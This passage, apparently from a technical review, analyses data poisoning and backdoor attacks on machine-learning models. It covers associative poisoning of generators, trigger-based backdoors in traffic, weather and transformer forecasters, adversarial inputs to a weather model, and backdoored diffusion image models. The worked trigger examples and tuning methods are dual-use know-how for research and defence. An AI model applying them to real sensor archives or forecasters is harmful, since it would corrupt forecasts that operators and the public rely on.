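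Random flips would explain the sudden collapse. Randomly flipping a share $r$ of yes/no labels multiplies the covariance between the label and any other column by $1-2r$. At 30%, the covariance falls to 40% of its original value but keeps its sign, so a classifier can still find roughly the right boundary. At 50%, the covariance is zero and the labels carry no information about the other columns.

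Random flips also change how often each label occurs. If 10% of machine records carry a fault label and an attacker flips one label in ten at random, that share rises to 18%. A developer who knows roughly how often the machines fail would notice the increase.

### Changing an association while every frequency stays the same

In associative poisoning, an attacker picks two features and changes how often they occur together in the training data, without changing how often either occurs. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows the training data and can alter it, but knows nothing about the model and has no control over training.

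Take two yes/no features of a machine, high temperature and high vibration. Each record falls into one of four cells, with probabilities $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that add up to 1. The attack moves an amount $\varepsilon$ between them:

| | Normal vibration | High vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Normal temperature | $a+\varepsilon$ | $b-\varepsilon$ |
| High temperature | $c-\varepsilon$ | $d+\varepsilon$ |

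In every row and column, one cell gains $\varepsilon$ and the other loses it, so the row and column totals, which give the marginal distributions of the two features, stay the same. A positive $\varepsilon$ can be as large as the smaller of $b$ and $c$, which empties a cell. A negative $\varepsilon$ lowers the correlation between the features and can go down to minus the smaller of $a$ and $d$.

The covariance of two yes/no features is $ad-bc$. After the attack it is

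$$(a+\varepsilon)(d+\varepsilon)-(b-\varepsilon)(c-\varepsilon) = ad-bc+\varepsilon$$

because the four probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by the two standard deviations, which depend only on the marginals and so haven't moved, gives the correlation. Write $u$ and $v$ for the probabilities that temperature and vibration are normal. If the features start out independent, then $ad-bc=0$ and the correlation after the attack is

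$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{uv(1-u)(1-v)}}$$

The attacker can also choose $\varepsilon = bc-ad$, which removes whatever association was there before and makes the two features independent.

Suppose there are 10,000 records, 2,500 in each cell, and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The attacker changes the vibration from normal to high in 500 records of hot machines, and from high to normal in 500 records of cool machines. That alters 1,000 records, or 10%. Half the records still show a hot machine and half still show high vibration. But the hot/high and cool/normal cells now hold 3,000 records each, and the other two hold 2,000 each, which raises the correlation between heat and vibration from 0 to 0.05/0.25 = 0.2.

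A generator that reproduced these proportions would produce records showing high vibration in 60% of hot machines and 40% of cool ones. A maintenance model trained on those records would therefore treat heat as a sign of high vibration. Engineers who used the model to schedule inspections would check the hot machines first, although the cool ones were just as likely to have high vibration.

An attacker who can only add records could reach the same proportions by adding 2,500, half of them hot with high vibration and half cool with normal vibration. This corresponds to $\alpha = 0.2$ in the mixture formula. It takes more records than altering existing ones, and it enlarges the dataset. In an archive that logs one row per second, a day with more than 86,400 rows is suspicious.

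Mohus and colleagues' stealth scale ranks attacks by the information about the clean data that a simple detector would need to notice them. A level-0 attack changes the number of records. A level-1 attack changes the distribution of a single feature, as the random label flips do. Associative poisoning is level 2, because it can be detected only from the joint frequencies of two features. The scale doesn't account for the content of individual records, so an attack could rank as very stealthy and still leave a visible seam in every image it altered.

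### The experiments on faces and food

Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on two image generators: Diffusion StyleGAN, a GAN that adds noise to the images during training, and DDPM-IP, a diffusion model. The images came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with yes/no attributes, and Recipe1M, a collection of food pictures with ingredient lists. They swapped whole images rather than editing them. To create more men with high cheekbones, for example, they replaced pictures of women with high cheekbones with pictures of men with the same feature from a held-out set. They trained ten clean and ten poisoned models for each comparison and used automatic classifiers to label the features in the output.

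The table gives the average correlation between the two features in the generated images. Image quality is measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with the model's own training set using statistics from an image-recognition network.

| Features | Generator | Correlation, clean → poisoned | Image quality after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion StyleGAN | 0.131 → 0.483 | Worse |
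| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion StyleGAN | −0.135 → 0.440 | Worse |
| Open mouth, lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 → 0.201 | No significant difference |
| High cheekbones, male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 → 0.161 | No significant difference |
| Olive oil, eggs | Diffusion StyleGAN | −0.143 → −0.117 | No significant difference |
| Vanilla extract, baking soda | Diffusion StyleGAN | 0.000 → 0.275 | Better |

The correlation moved in the intended direction in all six cases, and each shift was statistically significant, though the olive oil result is tiny. Mohus and colleagues describe the FID scores of clean and poisoned models as nearly identical, but their significance tests at the end of the paper show a difference in three of the six cases. These differences may be small ones that comparing ten clean models with ten poisoned ones was enough to detect. A developer with no clean model for comparison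 would probably not notice them, which is how Mohus and colleagues defend their claim that the attack is stealthy.

How much data they altered is harder to establish. Their example of the largest possible attack, for the pair high cheekbones and male, replaces 70,170 of 121,599 training images, or 58%. But they also write that the held-out set can replace at most 20% of the whole dataset without repeating a picture, which is only about 40,500 images. Just 13% of the training faces are men with high cheekbones. If the held-out set is similar, it contains about 5,300 of them, and the example requires 35,085. Each would have to appear between six and seven times on average, and that many copies are easy to find.

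If the poisoned models trained on the 58% version, the correlation in their training set was about 0.94, up from −0.25. In that case, the GAN reproduced about half of the shift and the diffusion model about a fifth. Mohus and colleagues attribute the weaker shift in the output to generators that match their data only approximately and to errors by the classifiers that labelled the output.

A smaller experiment on the GAN, using the open-mouth and lipstick pair, varied the share of face data the attacker controlled in steps of 5%. The rise in correlation became statistically significant when the attacker controlled 10% of the data. The attacker alters only some of the images they control, so fewer than 10% of the images were altered at that point.

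I have more doubts about the other half of the claim, that the frequency of each feature stays the same in the output. No test found a significant difference in these frequencies between clean and poisoned models. But across the 20 GANs in the cheekbones experiment, the share of generated faces with high cheekbones ranged from 5.8% to 50.6%, against about 45% in the training data. With that much variation between models, the tests could have missed a fairly large shift. This variation also weakens the premise that a generator fits its data well. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) likewise found that attribute frequencies shift between training and generated images even without an attack.

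### From pictures to sensor tables

No experiment has tried associative poisoning on a generator of sensor data, so the idea that it would work on readings from meters and thermometers is an inference. Mohus and colleagues say the attack does not depend on the type of data, but they list tabular data among what they have yet to test.

In some ways, tables should be easier to attack than images. A face generator has to learn what lipstick is from pixels, whereas temperature and vibration are columns that the model reads directly. The attacker can overwrite a single cell instead of finding a replacement picture. The results of Liu and colleagues also show that table generators reproduce altered relationships between columns.

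The main difficulty is that most sensor readings are continuous. Mohus and colleagues have a version of the attack for continuous features, which swaps values between records. Swapping the second feature of records $i$ and $j$ changes the covariance by

$$\frac{1}{n}(x_i-x_j)(y_j-y_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of records. Every value stays somewhere in the dataset, so both marginals are exactly as before. They prove that a series of such swaps can raise the correlation to the highest value that the marginals allow.

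The experiments were much less convincing than the proof. In the pictures of faces, the features were the average amounts of red, green and blue, and the attack replaced whole pictures with similar ones from the held-out set. Only one of six attacks on the GAN had a significant effect on the association. On the diffusion model, an attack meant to strengthen the link between green and blue significantly weakened it. The colours were already strongly correlated before the attack, as many sensors in one plant would be.

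Sensor data also have an order, which this theory does not account for. Moving a vibration reading from Tuesday afternoon to Friday night leaves the marginal distribution unchanged, but it may put a sudden jump into an otherwise smooth series. An attacker could swap whole stretches instead, but would then have to alter far more readings. The attack is best suited to data in which each record is a separate summary, such as one row per machine per day.

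Physical laws also constrain the attacker. In a water plant, a tank's level, its inflow and the state of its pump depend on one another, so changing the relationship between two of them may contradict the third. Mohus and colleagues extend the method to more than two features by applying it separately within each group of records that have the same values for all the other features. They didn't test this version, because the groups soon become too small to supply replacements.

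### Is the attack infeasible to detect?

The computation needed to detect level-2 attacks grows polynomially with the number of features under the formula Mohus and colleagues give, although they call the growth exponential and conclude that a simple detector is infeasible in practice. For $N$ records and $M$ features, they put the time needed to check every pair of features at the order of $NM^2$ and the memory at $M^2$, so ten times as many features take 100 times as long.

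Computing the correlation between every pair of columns in a sensor table takes little time. The cleaned SWaT recordings have 44 columns and about 450,000 rows. Correlating all 946 pairs of columns takes about 430 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in roughly a second. A table with a thousand channels and a million readings per channel would take about 500 billion, which is still only minutes on an ordinary computer.

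Computer scientists have found ways to avoid checking every pair. In the "light bulb problem", the task is to find the one correlated pair among $n$ random series of ones and minus ones. The obvious search takes at least $n^2$ time, according to *An Illuminating Algorithm for the Light Bulb Problem* (2018). Karppa, Kaski and Kohonen cut this to about $n^{1.582}$, according to *Generalizations of Matrix Multiplication can solve the Light Bulb Problem* (2023). These methods assume that all the other series are independent, but the channels of a real plant are not.

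If the detector has to consider combinations of every size, their number does grow exponentially with the number of columns. Forty-four columns contain 13,244 triples, which is manageable, but about 18 trillion subsets in all. Mohus and colleagues also raise a different obstacle for images, which is that the attacker can choose a feature nobody has labelled. A detector can't count how often smiles coincide with striped shirts until somebody has labelled both. Sensor channels already have names, although an attacker could still hide an association that appears only at a time lag or above some threshold.

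The attack is hard to detect because usually nobody knows which associations should be in the data. A correlation of 0.2 in 10,000 independent records is about 20 times the usual sampling error, so anyone who knew that heat and vibration were unrelated would notice the attack at once. Readings taken a second apart are also far from independent, so chance correlations in an archive are larger than the number of rows suggests. It would help to compare the correlation between every pair of measurements with the same correlation in an older copy that the attacker couldn't reach, provided the plant itself hadn't changed in the meantime.

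Mohus and colleagues propose a defence that first computes the association for every labelled pair, a calculation they had called infeasible. It then flags the most extreme pairs and alters the training data until the variables in each pair are independent. They acknowledge that a genuine association can be stronger than a planted one. In a water plant, the first pairs flagged might well include a pump and the flow through its pipe, and a generator trained on the altered data would produce records in which the flow does not depend on whether the pump is on.

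## How can a backdoor control a forecast made from sensor readings?

A backdoor is an extreme form of concentrating false records in one rare condition, such as very cold nights. The attacker invents a pattern that almost never occurs in genuine data, such as a particular wiggle in the last few readings, and adds training examples in which the same readings always follow it. Nearly every training example with that wiggle then comes from the attacker. A forecasting model that fits its data learns to predict the attacker's chosen readings when the wiggle appears, while its other forecasts change little.

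Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented in *BACKTIME* what they believe is the first backdoor attack on forecasts of many channels at once. They tested it on recordings from real sensors, using models that give a single forecast for each input. The attacker can edit the training data but doesn't run the training, and doesn't need to know which model the developer will use.

### Writing the trigger and the target pattern

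The attacker first picks the channels whose forecasts they want to control. BackTime works with any choice of channels, and the main experiments targeted 30% of them.

The attacker then picks the moments to poison. Lin and colleagues first trained an ordinary forecaster on PEMS03, a set of traffic readings from 358 detectors on Californian highways. They sorted the moments into ten groups by the size of the forecaster's errors, poisoned one group at a time with the same crude trigger, and trained a new model on each altered dataset. The attack worked best at the moments with the largest errors. A likely reason is that the readings before such moments carry little information about what comes next, so the trigger can influence the forecast more easily. BackTime therefore trains a stand-in forecaster on the data and poisons the 3% of moments with the largest errors.

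At each chosen moment, the attacker takes the last untouched reading as a base level. The attacker then replaces the next few readings with the base plus the trigger, and the ones after that with the base plus the target pattern. The trigger may differ from the base by at most 0.2 standard deviations of the training data, and the target pattern by at most 0.4.

Take a detector that counts vehicles every five minutes, and a forecaster that reads the past 12 counts and predicts the next 12. The trigger lasts 4 steps and the target pattern 7, as in the experiments. Suppose the detector counted 200 vehicles at 7:55 and the standard deviation is 100. The trigger can then shift the count by up to 20 vehicles and the target pattern by up to 40. The altered record might look like this:

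| Part of the record | Times | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Last genuine reading | 7:55 | 200 |
| Trigger | 8:00 to 8:15 | 212, 186, 215, 187 |
| Target pattern | 8:20 to 8:50 | 210, 220, 230, 240, 230, 220, 210 |

Months later, the attacker replaces four readings in the live stream between 17:00 and 17:15 with readings of this kind. The model then forecasts a low hump from 17:20 onwards, regardless of the actual traffic. Even with a limit of 0.4 standard deviations, the error can be large because the target pattern replaces the forecast that the model would otherwise have made. If the real count is about to double in the evening rush, for example, the forecast will not show the increase.

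### Tuning the trigger

The last step is to find a trigger that the developer's model will learn well. The problem has the same nested form as Kravchik and colleagues' attack on industrial detectors. Slightly simplified, Lin and colleagues write it as:

$$\min_g \sum_t \beta(t)\,L_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_t),\,y_t\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \sum_t L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(x_t),\,y_t\big)$$

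Here $g$ is the trigger, $f_\theta$ is the forecaster with parameters $\theta$, and $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the past and future halves of a window in the poisoned record. The right-hand side is again the developer's ordinary training. On the left, the attacker adjusts the trigger to bring the trained model's forecast as close as possible to the future values the attacker wrote. The weight $\beta(t)$ sets how much each window counts. The target pattern is fixed in advance, so the attacker searches only for the trigger.

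BackTime alternates between training the stand-in forecaster and improving the trigger, because an exact solution would require training a new forecaster for every trigger the attacker tries. In each round, it trains the stand-in a little on the poisoned record, holds it fixed while improving the trigger, and rewrites the record with the improved trigger. Before the first round, BackTime trains the stand-in briefly on clean data, because the process was unstable when it started from random parameters.

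BackTime generates a new trigger for each moment from the six readings before it, using a small graph neural network that passes information between related channels. It treats channels as related if their slow variations, such as trends and daily cycles, are alike, because a trigger that works on one detector will probably work on a similar one. A forecaster learns large triggers more easily, so without a cap the network made them larger and larger. BackTime therefore caps their size and adds a penalty that pushes the values of each trigger to sum to about zero, as in the example, so that they fluctuate like ordinary noise.

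The network uses only earlier readings because the attacker has to choose each false value before the reading is sent. By the time the attacker knows the true traffic at 17:15, it is too late to change the count for 17:00.

### One poisoned moment in 34 windows

A poisoned example is harder to define when windows overlap than in an image dataset, where each picture either has the attacker's patch or doesn't. In the traffic example, the 11 altered readings appear, in whole or in part, in 34 windows of 24 readings each, and the model learns different things from different windows.

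In 15 of these windows, the forecast period begins before the trigger is complete. The model learns to predict altered readings without the full trigger in its input, which can only hurt its ordinary forecasts. In another 7, the past half contains the whole trigger and the future half contains at least part of the target pattern. In the last 12, the target pattern ends before the forecast period begins, so the model learns to predict genuine traffic from past readings that were partly altered.

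BackTime handles this with the weight $\beta(t)$, which is the share of the target pattern that lies in a window's future half, or zero if the past half doesn't contain the whole trigger. In the example, the window whose forecast starts at 8:20 has a weight of 1, the next one has 6/7, and the one starting at 8:50 has 1/7. Only one window in 34 has the whole trigger in its past half and the whole pattern in its future half.

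The weight affects only the attacker's tuning. The developer doesn't know about the poison and trains on all 34 windows alike. (The 3% injection rate counts moments such as 8:20, so it isn't the share of altered readings or windows.)

### Results on traffic, weather and transformers

Lin and colleagues poisoned five datasets and trained three forecasters (TimesNet, FEDformer and Autoformer) on each. The attacker tuned the poison using FEDformer as a stand-in for the victim's model, so the other two forecasters test whether the poison works on other designs. Three of the datasets contain traffic readings, one contains 21 types of measurement from a weather station, and one, ETTm1, contains the load and oil temperature of an electricity transformer.

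The table shows two errors, averaged over the three forecasters for a cone-shaped target pattern, in each dataset's own units. Clean error is the mean absolute difference between forecasts on untouched inputs and what really happened. Attack error is the mean absolute difference between forecasts on inputs with a trigger and the attacker's target pattern, so a low value means the attack works. "Random trigger" is a simpler attack that inserts one random trigger at randomly chosen moments.

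| Dataset | Clean error, no attack → BackTime | Attack error, no attack | Attack error, random trigger | Attack error, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (traffic) | 17.27 → 18.23 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 (traffic) | 24.34 → 22.60 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 (traffic) | 19.30 → 19.67 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 → 8.43 | 94.43 | 23.76 | 15.49 |
| ETTm1 (transformer) | 1.25 → 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 |

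On PEMS03, the average attack error fell from 35.62 to 17.52, while clean error rose from 17.27 to 18.23. With a trigger in the input, the forecast was about as close to the attacker's pattern as an ordinary forecast is to the actual readings. The attack also worked on forecasters that the attacker hadn't tuned it for, reducing attack error from 38.38 to 17.68 on Autoformer and from 28.63 to 20.83 on TimesNet.

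Lin and colleagues obtained the figure of 35.62 on inputs without triggers, so it measures only how far ordinary forecasts lie from a pattern the model was never trained to produce. Isolating the effect of the poisoned training would require feeding the same triggers to the clean model, and they don't report doing this.

The random trigger is a better comparison, and it accounts for three quarters of the fall on PEMS03. Much of the attack's strength apparently comes from writing the same pattern after any recognisable trigger, and the rest comes from the tuning. How much the tuning adds depends on the forecaster. On PEMS03, a random trigger had no effect on TimesNet but worked almost as well as BackTime on FEDformer (15.70 against 14.05). On PEMS04, it beat BackTime on FEDformer (16.67 against 25.92).

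A forecast can also have a low attack error without having the right shape. In the traffic example, a forecast that repeated the last genuine count of 200 would miss the hump by only 23 vehicles on average, so a model that had learned only to predict level traffic after a trigger would score fairly well.

Clean error fell after poisoning on three of the five datasets, although false data are unlikely to improve a forecaster. On PEMS04, FEDformer's clean error was 28.83 without poisoning and 17.95 after poisoning with a random trigger, so the training run without poisoning probably went badly. Each result averages only three training runs, so a 5.6% rise in clean error, as on PEMS03, is hard to distinguish from chance.

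Two other target patterns, an upward trend and an up-and-down shape, gave similar attack errors on PEMS03. Poisoning 1.5% of the moments instead of 3% still worked. Attacking more channels strengthened the attack at first and then weakened it, perhaps because the relationships among many channels are harder to learn. Two anomaly detectors did little better than chance at finding the altered stretches.

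### Longer forecasts

BackTime's forecasts cover 12 steps, or one hour of traffic. Planners often need much longer forecasts. *BadTime*, as revised in October 2026, extends the attack to forecasts of up to 720 steps and reports that BackTime barely works at 96 steps or more.

A short trigger has to influence a forecast hundreds of steps long, while the poisoned values make up a tiny part of the training data. BadTime spreads its trigger over the channels that most influence the target channel. For each of these, it estimates how long a change takes to show up in the target and uses that delay to place that part of the trigger. Temperature, for example, can affect electricity demand several hours later. The trigger starts as a copy of real readings and changes along with the model during training.

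The attacker also poisons both windows whose real future already resembles the target pattern and windows whose real future differs from it as much as possible. With only one kind, the model might learn to associate the pattern with whatever else those windows have in common instead of with the trigger.

The experiments covered seven datasets, mostly of sensor readings, and six forecasters that give one answer per input. Averaged over all 42 combinations, attack error was 0.673 for BackTime and 0.288 for BadTime, and BadTime raised clean error by only 0.7%. For one forecaster on hourly transformer data, the attack errors were:

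| Forecast length | No attack | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 steps | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 steps | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 steps | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| 720 steps | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

These numbers are on a different scale from BackTime's own. They also include some ordinary forecasting error, because they cover the whole forecast of the target channel and the target pattern fills only the first 55% of it.

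BadTime requires a much more powerful attacker. The model's developer sends the data and the model design to an outside company for training, and the attacker runs that company's platform. The attacker can therefore change the training procedure as well as the data, which someone who can only edit an archive cannot do. Ordinary training averages the error over every channel and step, so the few poisoned values have little influence. BadTime calculates their error separately and gives it extra weight. When the ordinary training objective replaced this one, attack error on the hourly transformer data rose from 0.312 to 0.561, which cancels about half of the attack's effect.

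This makes the comparison with BackTime uneven, since BackTime was meant for an attacker who only edits data. The comparison may also misrepresent BackTime. *BadTime* says BackTime poisons the moments where a model's prediction is closest to the target pattern, but BackTime poisons the moments that a clean model predicts worst.

The revised BadTime spreads its trigger over several channels but doesn't need control of every input. Its more demanding assumption is that the attacker controls the training. By default, the live trigger changes 14 readings in each of two channels, 28 in all. For the dataset with 321 electricity customers, that is fewer than one in a thousand of the model's input values. Controlling more channels weakened the attack, because the experiment kept the trigger's total length fixed and so split it into shorter pieces.

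### Delayed patterns

BackTime's target pattern starts immediately after the trigger and at the same time in every channel. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who flipped labels in tables about people. In their example, an attacker inserts the trigger at about 18:00 and wants the forecast to show false congestion half an hour later on the side roads, an hour later on the main highway, and two and a half hours later near metro stations.

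Liu and colleagues' temporally decoupled attack gives each channel $s$ its own delay $\Delta_s$ and writes the pattern starting at step $t+\Delta_s$ instead of $t$. The network that generates the trigger receives the intended delays as an extra input, so it can produce different triggers for different delays. The forecaster learns which delay goes with which trigger. When they removed this input, attack error for Autoformer on PEMS03 rose from 16.94 to 30.64.

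The attacker has the full training set but doesn't know the developer's model. On PEMS03, the better of two versions of the attack had an average attack error of 17.21, compared with 22.04 for BackTime. The BackTime figure isn't comparable with the 17.52 that Lin and colleagues reported, because it averages over separate BackTime models, one for each possible delay. A simpler method, which copies its triggers from real readings that came before a similar pattern, had an error of 18.61. The attack's advantage over this method was clearer on the weather data, where its error was 3.48 and the simpler method's was 7.39.

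The tested delays were much shorter than those in the example. A 7-step pattern in a 12-step forecast can start at only six positions, so with traffic readings every five minutes, the longest possible delay is 25 minutes. The attacker also needs wide access to the archive. In the experiments, each poisoned moment affected a new random 30% of the channels, and PEMS03 had several hundred such moments, so almost every detector's record contained some poisoned readings.

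All three attacks target models that produce one forecast per input. A model that samples its forecasts would learn a distribution of futures for inputs with a trigger. If nearly all the training examples with that trigger came from the attacker, most of the model's samples should follow the target pattern. None of the three papers tested such a model or a time-series foundation model, which learns from many datasets before a developer adapts it. In a foundation model, the poison would make up a smaller share of the training data, and its effect would have to survive the adaptation.

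### Why not simply falsify the live reading?

Every backdoor requires the attacker to insert a trigger into the live readings. An attacker who can do that could presumably falsify the readings directly, without poisoning the training data and waiting months for the developer to train on it.

On PEMS03, the trigger requires 107 detectors (30% of the 358 channels) to each report four false readings within 20 minutes. Someone with that much control over California's highway sensors could fake a traffic jam without a backdoor. This objection is hard to answer for PEMS03, but it is weaker where one device supplies several channels. All 21 channels in the weather data come from one station, so an intruder in a single data logger could write the whole trigger.

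In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a weather model that samples its forecasts, by changing only its live inputs and leaving its training data and parameters untouched. GenCast takes as input the two most recent states of the global atmosphere, each with more than five million values on a grid. The attacker adds a little noise to both, chosen to push the forecast for two days later towards a particular result.

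To choose the noise, the attacker has to calculate how each input value affects the forecast. GenCast removes noise in 40 stages for every 12-hour step, so the exact calculation takes too much computation. Imgrund and colleagues approximated each step with two stages, one at a high noise level and one at a low level. They drew new noise levels in each of 50 rounds so that the result wouldn't depend on a single draw. Because the model samples its forecasts, the false input has to work whichever random numbers the forecaster uses.

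Tests of the attack covered 100 randomly chosen large population centres on dates in 2022, and used the median of five sampled forecasts to measure its effect. The added noise was limited to 0.25% of the usual error in the short-range forecasts that weather services use to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. At that limit, the attack raised forecasts by an average of 24.6 °C for temperature, 30.7 metres per second for wind speed and 221 millimetres for 12-hour rainfall. On average, less than half that much noise was enough to produce a forecast of extreme weather.

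The attack could also hide real events. In tests on past data, it removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from the coastal forecast and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. A statistical test given the exact level of natural noise would have detected only about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature, and 0.2% of those on rainfall.

These results support the objection, since a model that nobody has poisoned can be extremely sensitive to small changes in its input. But the attacker in this study needs the model's parameters. GenCast's are public, while those of a utility's own demand forecaster usually aren't. Without them, an attacker could use trial and error, but this would be slow because a weather service issues one forecast per time step. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 attempts at 12-hour intervals would take about 500 days. They also changed the finished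 grid, not the raw readings from which weather services calculate it. A real attacker's false values would have to survive that calculation.

Trial and error is easier against a service that answers at any time. In *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) describe an attacker who sends altered wearable readings to a cloud service that recognises activities, and learns from its responses which small changes lead to a wrong answer. They call this a backdoor, but it is a live attack as defined here because the attacker never touches the training data.

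A backdoor's main advantage is that the attacker needs neither the model's parameters nor repeated queries. This advantage is limited, because BackTime's attacker already has the training data and a stand-in forecaster, and could use the stand-in to design false live readings for an unpoisoned model. Imgrund and colleagues suggest a similar method that uses a copy of the target model, but they didn't test it.

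A simple experiment would show whether a backdoor gives an attacker more control over the forecast than falsifying live readings alone. It would compare two attackers who can alter the same live channels within the same limit, only one of whom has also poisoned the training data. The three backdoor papers show that a backdoor can work, but none reports this comparison. Lin and colleagues and *BadTime* measured the clean model on unaltered inputs, and the main comparison in *Beyond Immediate Activation* is between different ways of poisoning.

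An attacker who uses a backdoor also still needs continued access to the readings. The traffic forecaster issues a new forecast every five minutes. At 17:20, its input contains the trigger followed by a genuine reading, whereas in training the trigger was followed by the start of the target pattern. The false forecast may therefore fade unless the attacker keeps altering readings. Imgrund and colleagues point out the same problem for GenCast, where the attacker would have to continue the attack until somebody acts on the forecast. A backdoor is better suited to a forecast that people use once, such as one that sets the next day's electricity purchases.

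A backdoor would be most useful to someone whose access shrinks over time. A contractor might have write access to a utility's archive for one afternoon and afterwards control only the meter in their own house. Falsifying that meter's readings would hardly change the forecast for a whole district, but a backdoor might let those readings change it. The published attacks come close to this case but were not tested in it. BackTime needs only the archive to plant the backdoor, but in its traffic experiments the live trigger covers scores of detectors. BadTime needs only two live channels, although its attacker has to run the training.

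## How are image and signal generators poisoned, and can they pass the poison on?

The trigger for a backdoored forecaster appears in the past readings it takes as input. A diffusion model that generates images from scratch starts from random noise instead, usually with a caption or class label describing the image, so the attacker has to tie the unwanted behaviour to the noise, the caption or the label. The evidence comes from models that generate images, including photographs of skin and traffic signs. The same attacks might work on meter readings, because a diffusion model processes a window of readings much as it does an image, as a grid of numbers, but this is an inference.

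### How a diffusion model learns to remove noise

Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, give the formula by which the training program mixes a real picture $x_0$ with noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a set of random numbers, one for each pixel value. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, often step 1,000. By then the picture is almost entirely noise.

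The network receives the noisy picture and the step number, and predicts the noise the program added. Training minimises the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$ at that step, and the random number $\epsilon$ is −1. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. If the network correctly predicts −1, the original value is (−0.2 + 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. No network could predict the noise from one pixel, but the neighbouring pixels show whether that pixel belongs to a dark tyre or a bright sky. The network therefore has to learn what pictures look like to predict the noise well.

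To generate a new picture, the model works back from the last step to step 0. At each step it removes a little of the noise it predicts and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. Faster versions skip most of the steps.

### A pattern in the starting noise

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) presented *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* as the first backdoor study of diffusion models. Their attack, BadDiffusion, puts the trigger in the noise from which the model starts generating an image. In one demonstration, the model generated faces from ordinary noise, but a picture of a cat whenever the noise contained a pair of eyeglasses.

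To achieve this, the attacker adds a second way of mixing pictures with noise. Let $y$ be the cat and $r$ a training picture with the eyeglasses pasted on. For the poisoned examples, the training program uses

$$x'_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y+(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

At the first step this is almost exactly the cat, and by the last step only noise on top of a picture with eyeglasses remains. The attacker also changes the error that training minimises, so that on these examples the network has to predict a multiple of $r$ as well as the noise. It learns to remove both and arrive at the cat.

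Chou and colleagues planted the backdoor by training public models a little further. On CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, poisoning 5% of the training images was enough for most combinations of trigger and target. On larger pictures of faces, 20% was enough. The quality of ordinary output barely fell and sometimes improved.

BadDiffusion assumes that the attacker trains the model and publishes it for others to download. An attacker who can only edit stored pictures couldn't carry out this attack, because nothing in the archive can put the eyeglasses trigger into the starting noise. The developer's own program draws that noise, and an edited picture has almost vanished by the last step of adding it.

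The attacker also needs access to the noise when the user runs the model, but the user's own computer draws that noise. For this reason, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEMPO-Diffusion* that such attacks have little practical value. Repairing damaged pictures is a partial exception, because the user supplies the damaged picture and it can contain the trigger. Chou and colleagues showed that BadDiffusion also works for this task. The equivalent for sensors would be a model that fills gaps in a series, since it takes the readings around the gap as input.

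### Attacks that change only the data

Early work gives the impression that a backdoor in a diffusion model always requires control of the training. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared five earlier attacks and found that all of them changed the training objective as well as the data. Three also changed how the model samples. Someone who tampers with sensors usually controls only the data, so they couldn't use any of these attacks.

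Pan and colleagues applied the method of BadNets, an early attack on image classifiers, to Stable Diffusion, a widely used model that generates images from captions. They took pictures of things other than garbage trucks, pasted a small patch on each, and captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck". They left the real pictures of garbage trucks unchanged and did not alter the training procedure. The training pictures came from ImageNette, which has ten classes, and the altered ones made up 10% of the training set.

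They asked the poisoned model for 1,000 pictures of a garbage truck and had a separately trained classifier sort them:

| What the picture showed | Share |
|---|---|
| Something else, with the patch | 54% |
| A garbage truck with the patch | 19.4% |
| Something else, without the patch | 0.5% |
| A normal garbage truck | 26.1% |

The patch appeared in 73.4% of the pictures. On the other prompts, image quality was about the same as for a clean model. An attacker therefore does not always need to control the training. Tying the behaviour to a pattern in the starting noise still requires that control, but captions and labels are part of the data, and anyone who can edit them can decide what the model learns to draw for each one.

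(Pan and colleagues call the patch the trigger, as it would be in an attack on a classifier. In the generator, however, the patch is part of the output, and the prompt sets it off. An ordinary user who wants a garbage truck will do this by accident.)

The false records make up 10% of the training data, but they are concentrated in one class, like the false readings on very cold nights. If the ten classes are about the same size, half the pictures with the garbage truck caption carry the patch, and a generator that reproduced its training data exactly would put it on half its garbage trucks. The model put it on 73.4%, about one and a half times as many. Pan and colleagues call this effect trigger amplification and found it at every poisoning rate they compared. It got stronger when they raised the guidance weight, a setting that makes the model follow the prompt more closely. One plausible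 reason is that guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes one prompt from the others, and the patch appears with only one prompt.

The 19.4% is the most interesting result because no garbage truck in the training data had a patch. The model had learned to associate the patch and the truck separately with the same caption, and it combined them. When 1% of the training images had the patch, most of the patched outputs showed the correct object. From about 5% upwards, most showed the wrong object.

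When Pan and colleagues put the patch on training pictures that appeared more than once, the model produced more pictures that didn't match the prompt. Sensor archives might be vulnerable to the same effect, since a machine running at a steady load produces many nearly identical stretches of data.

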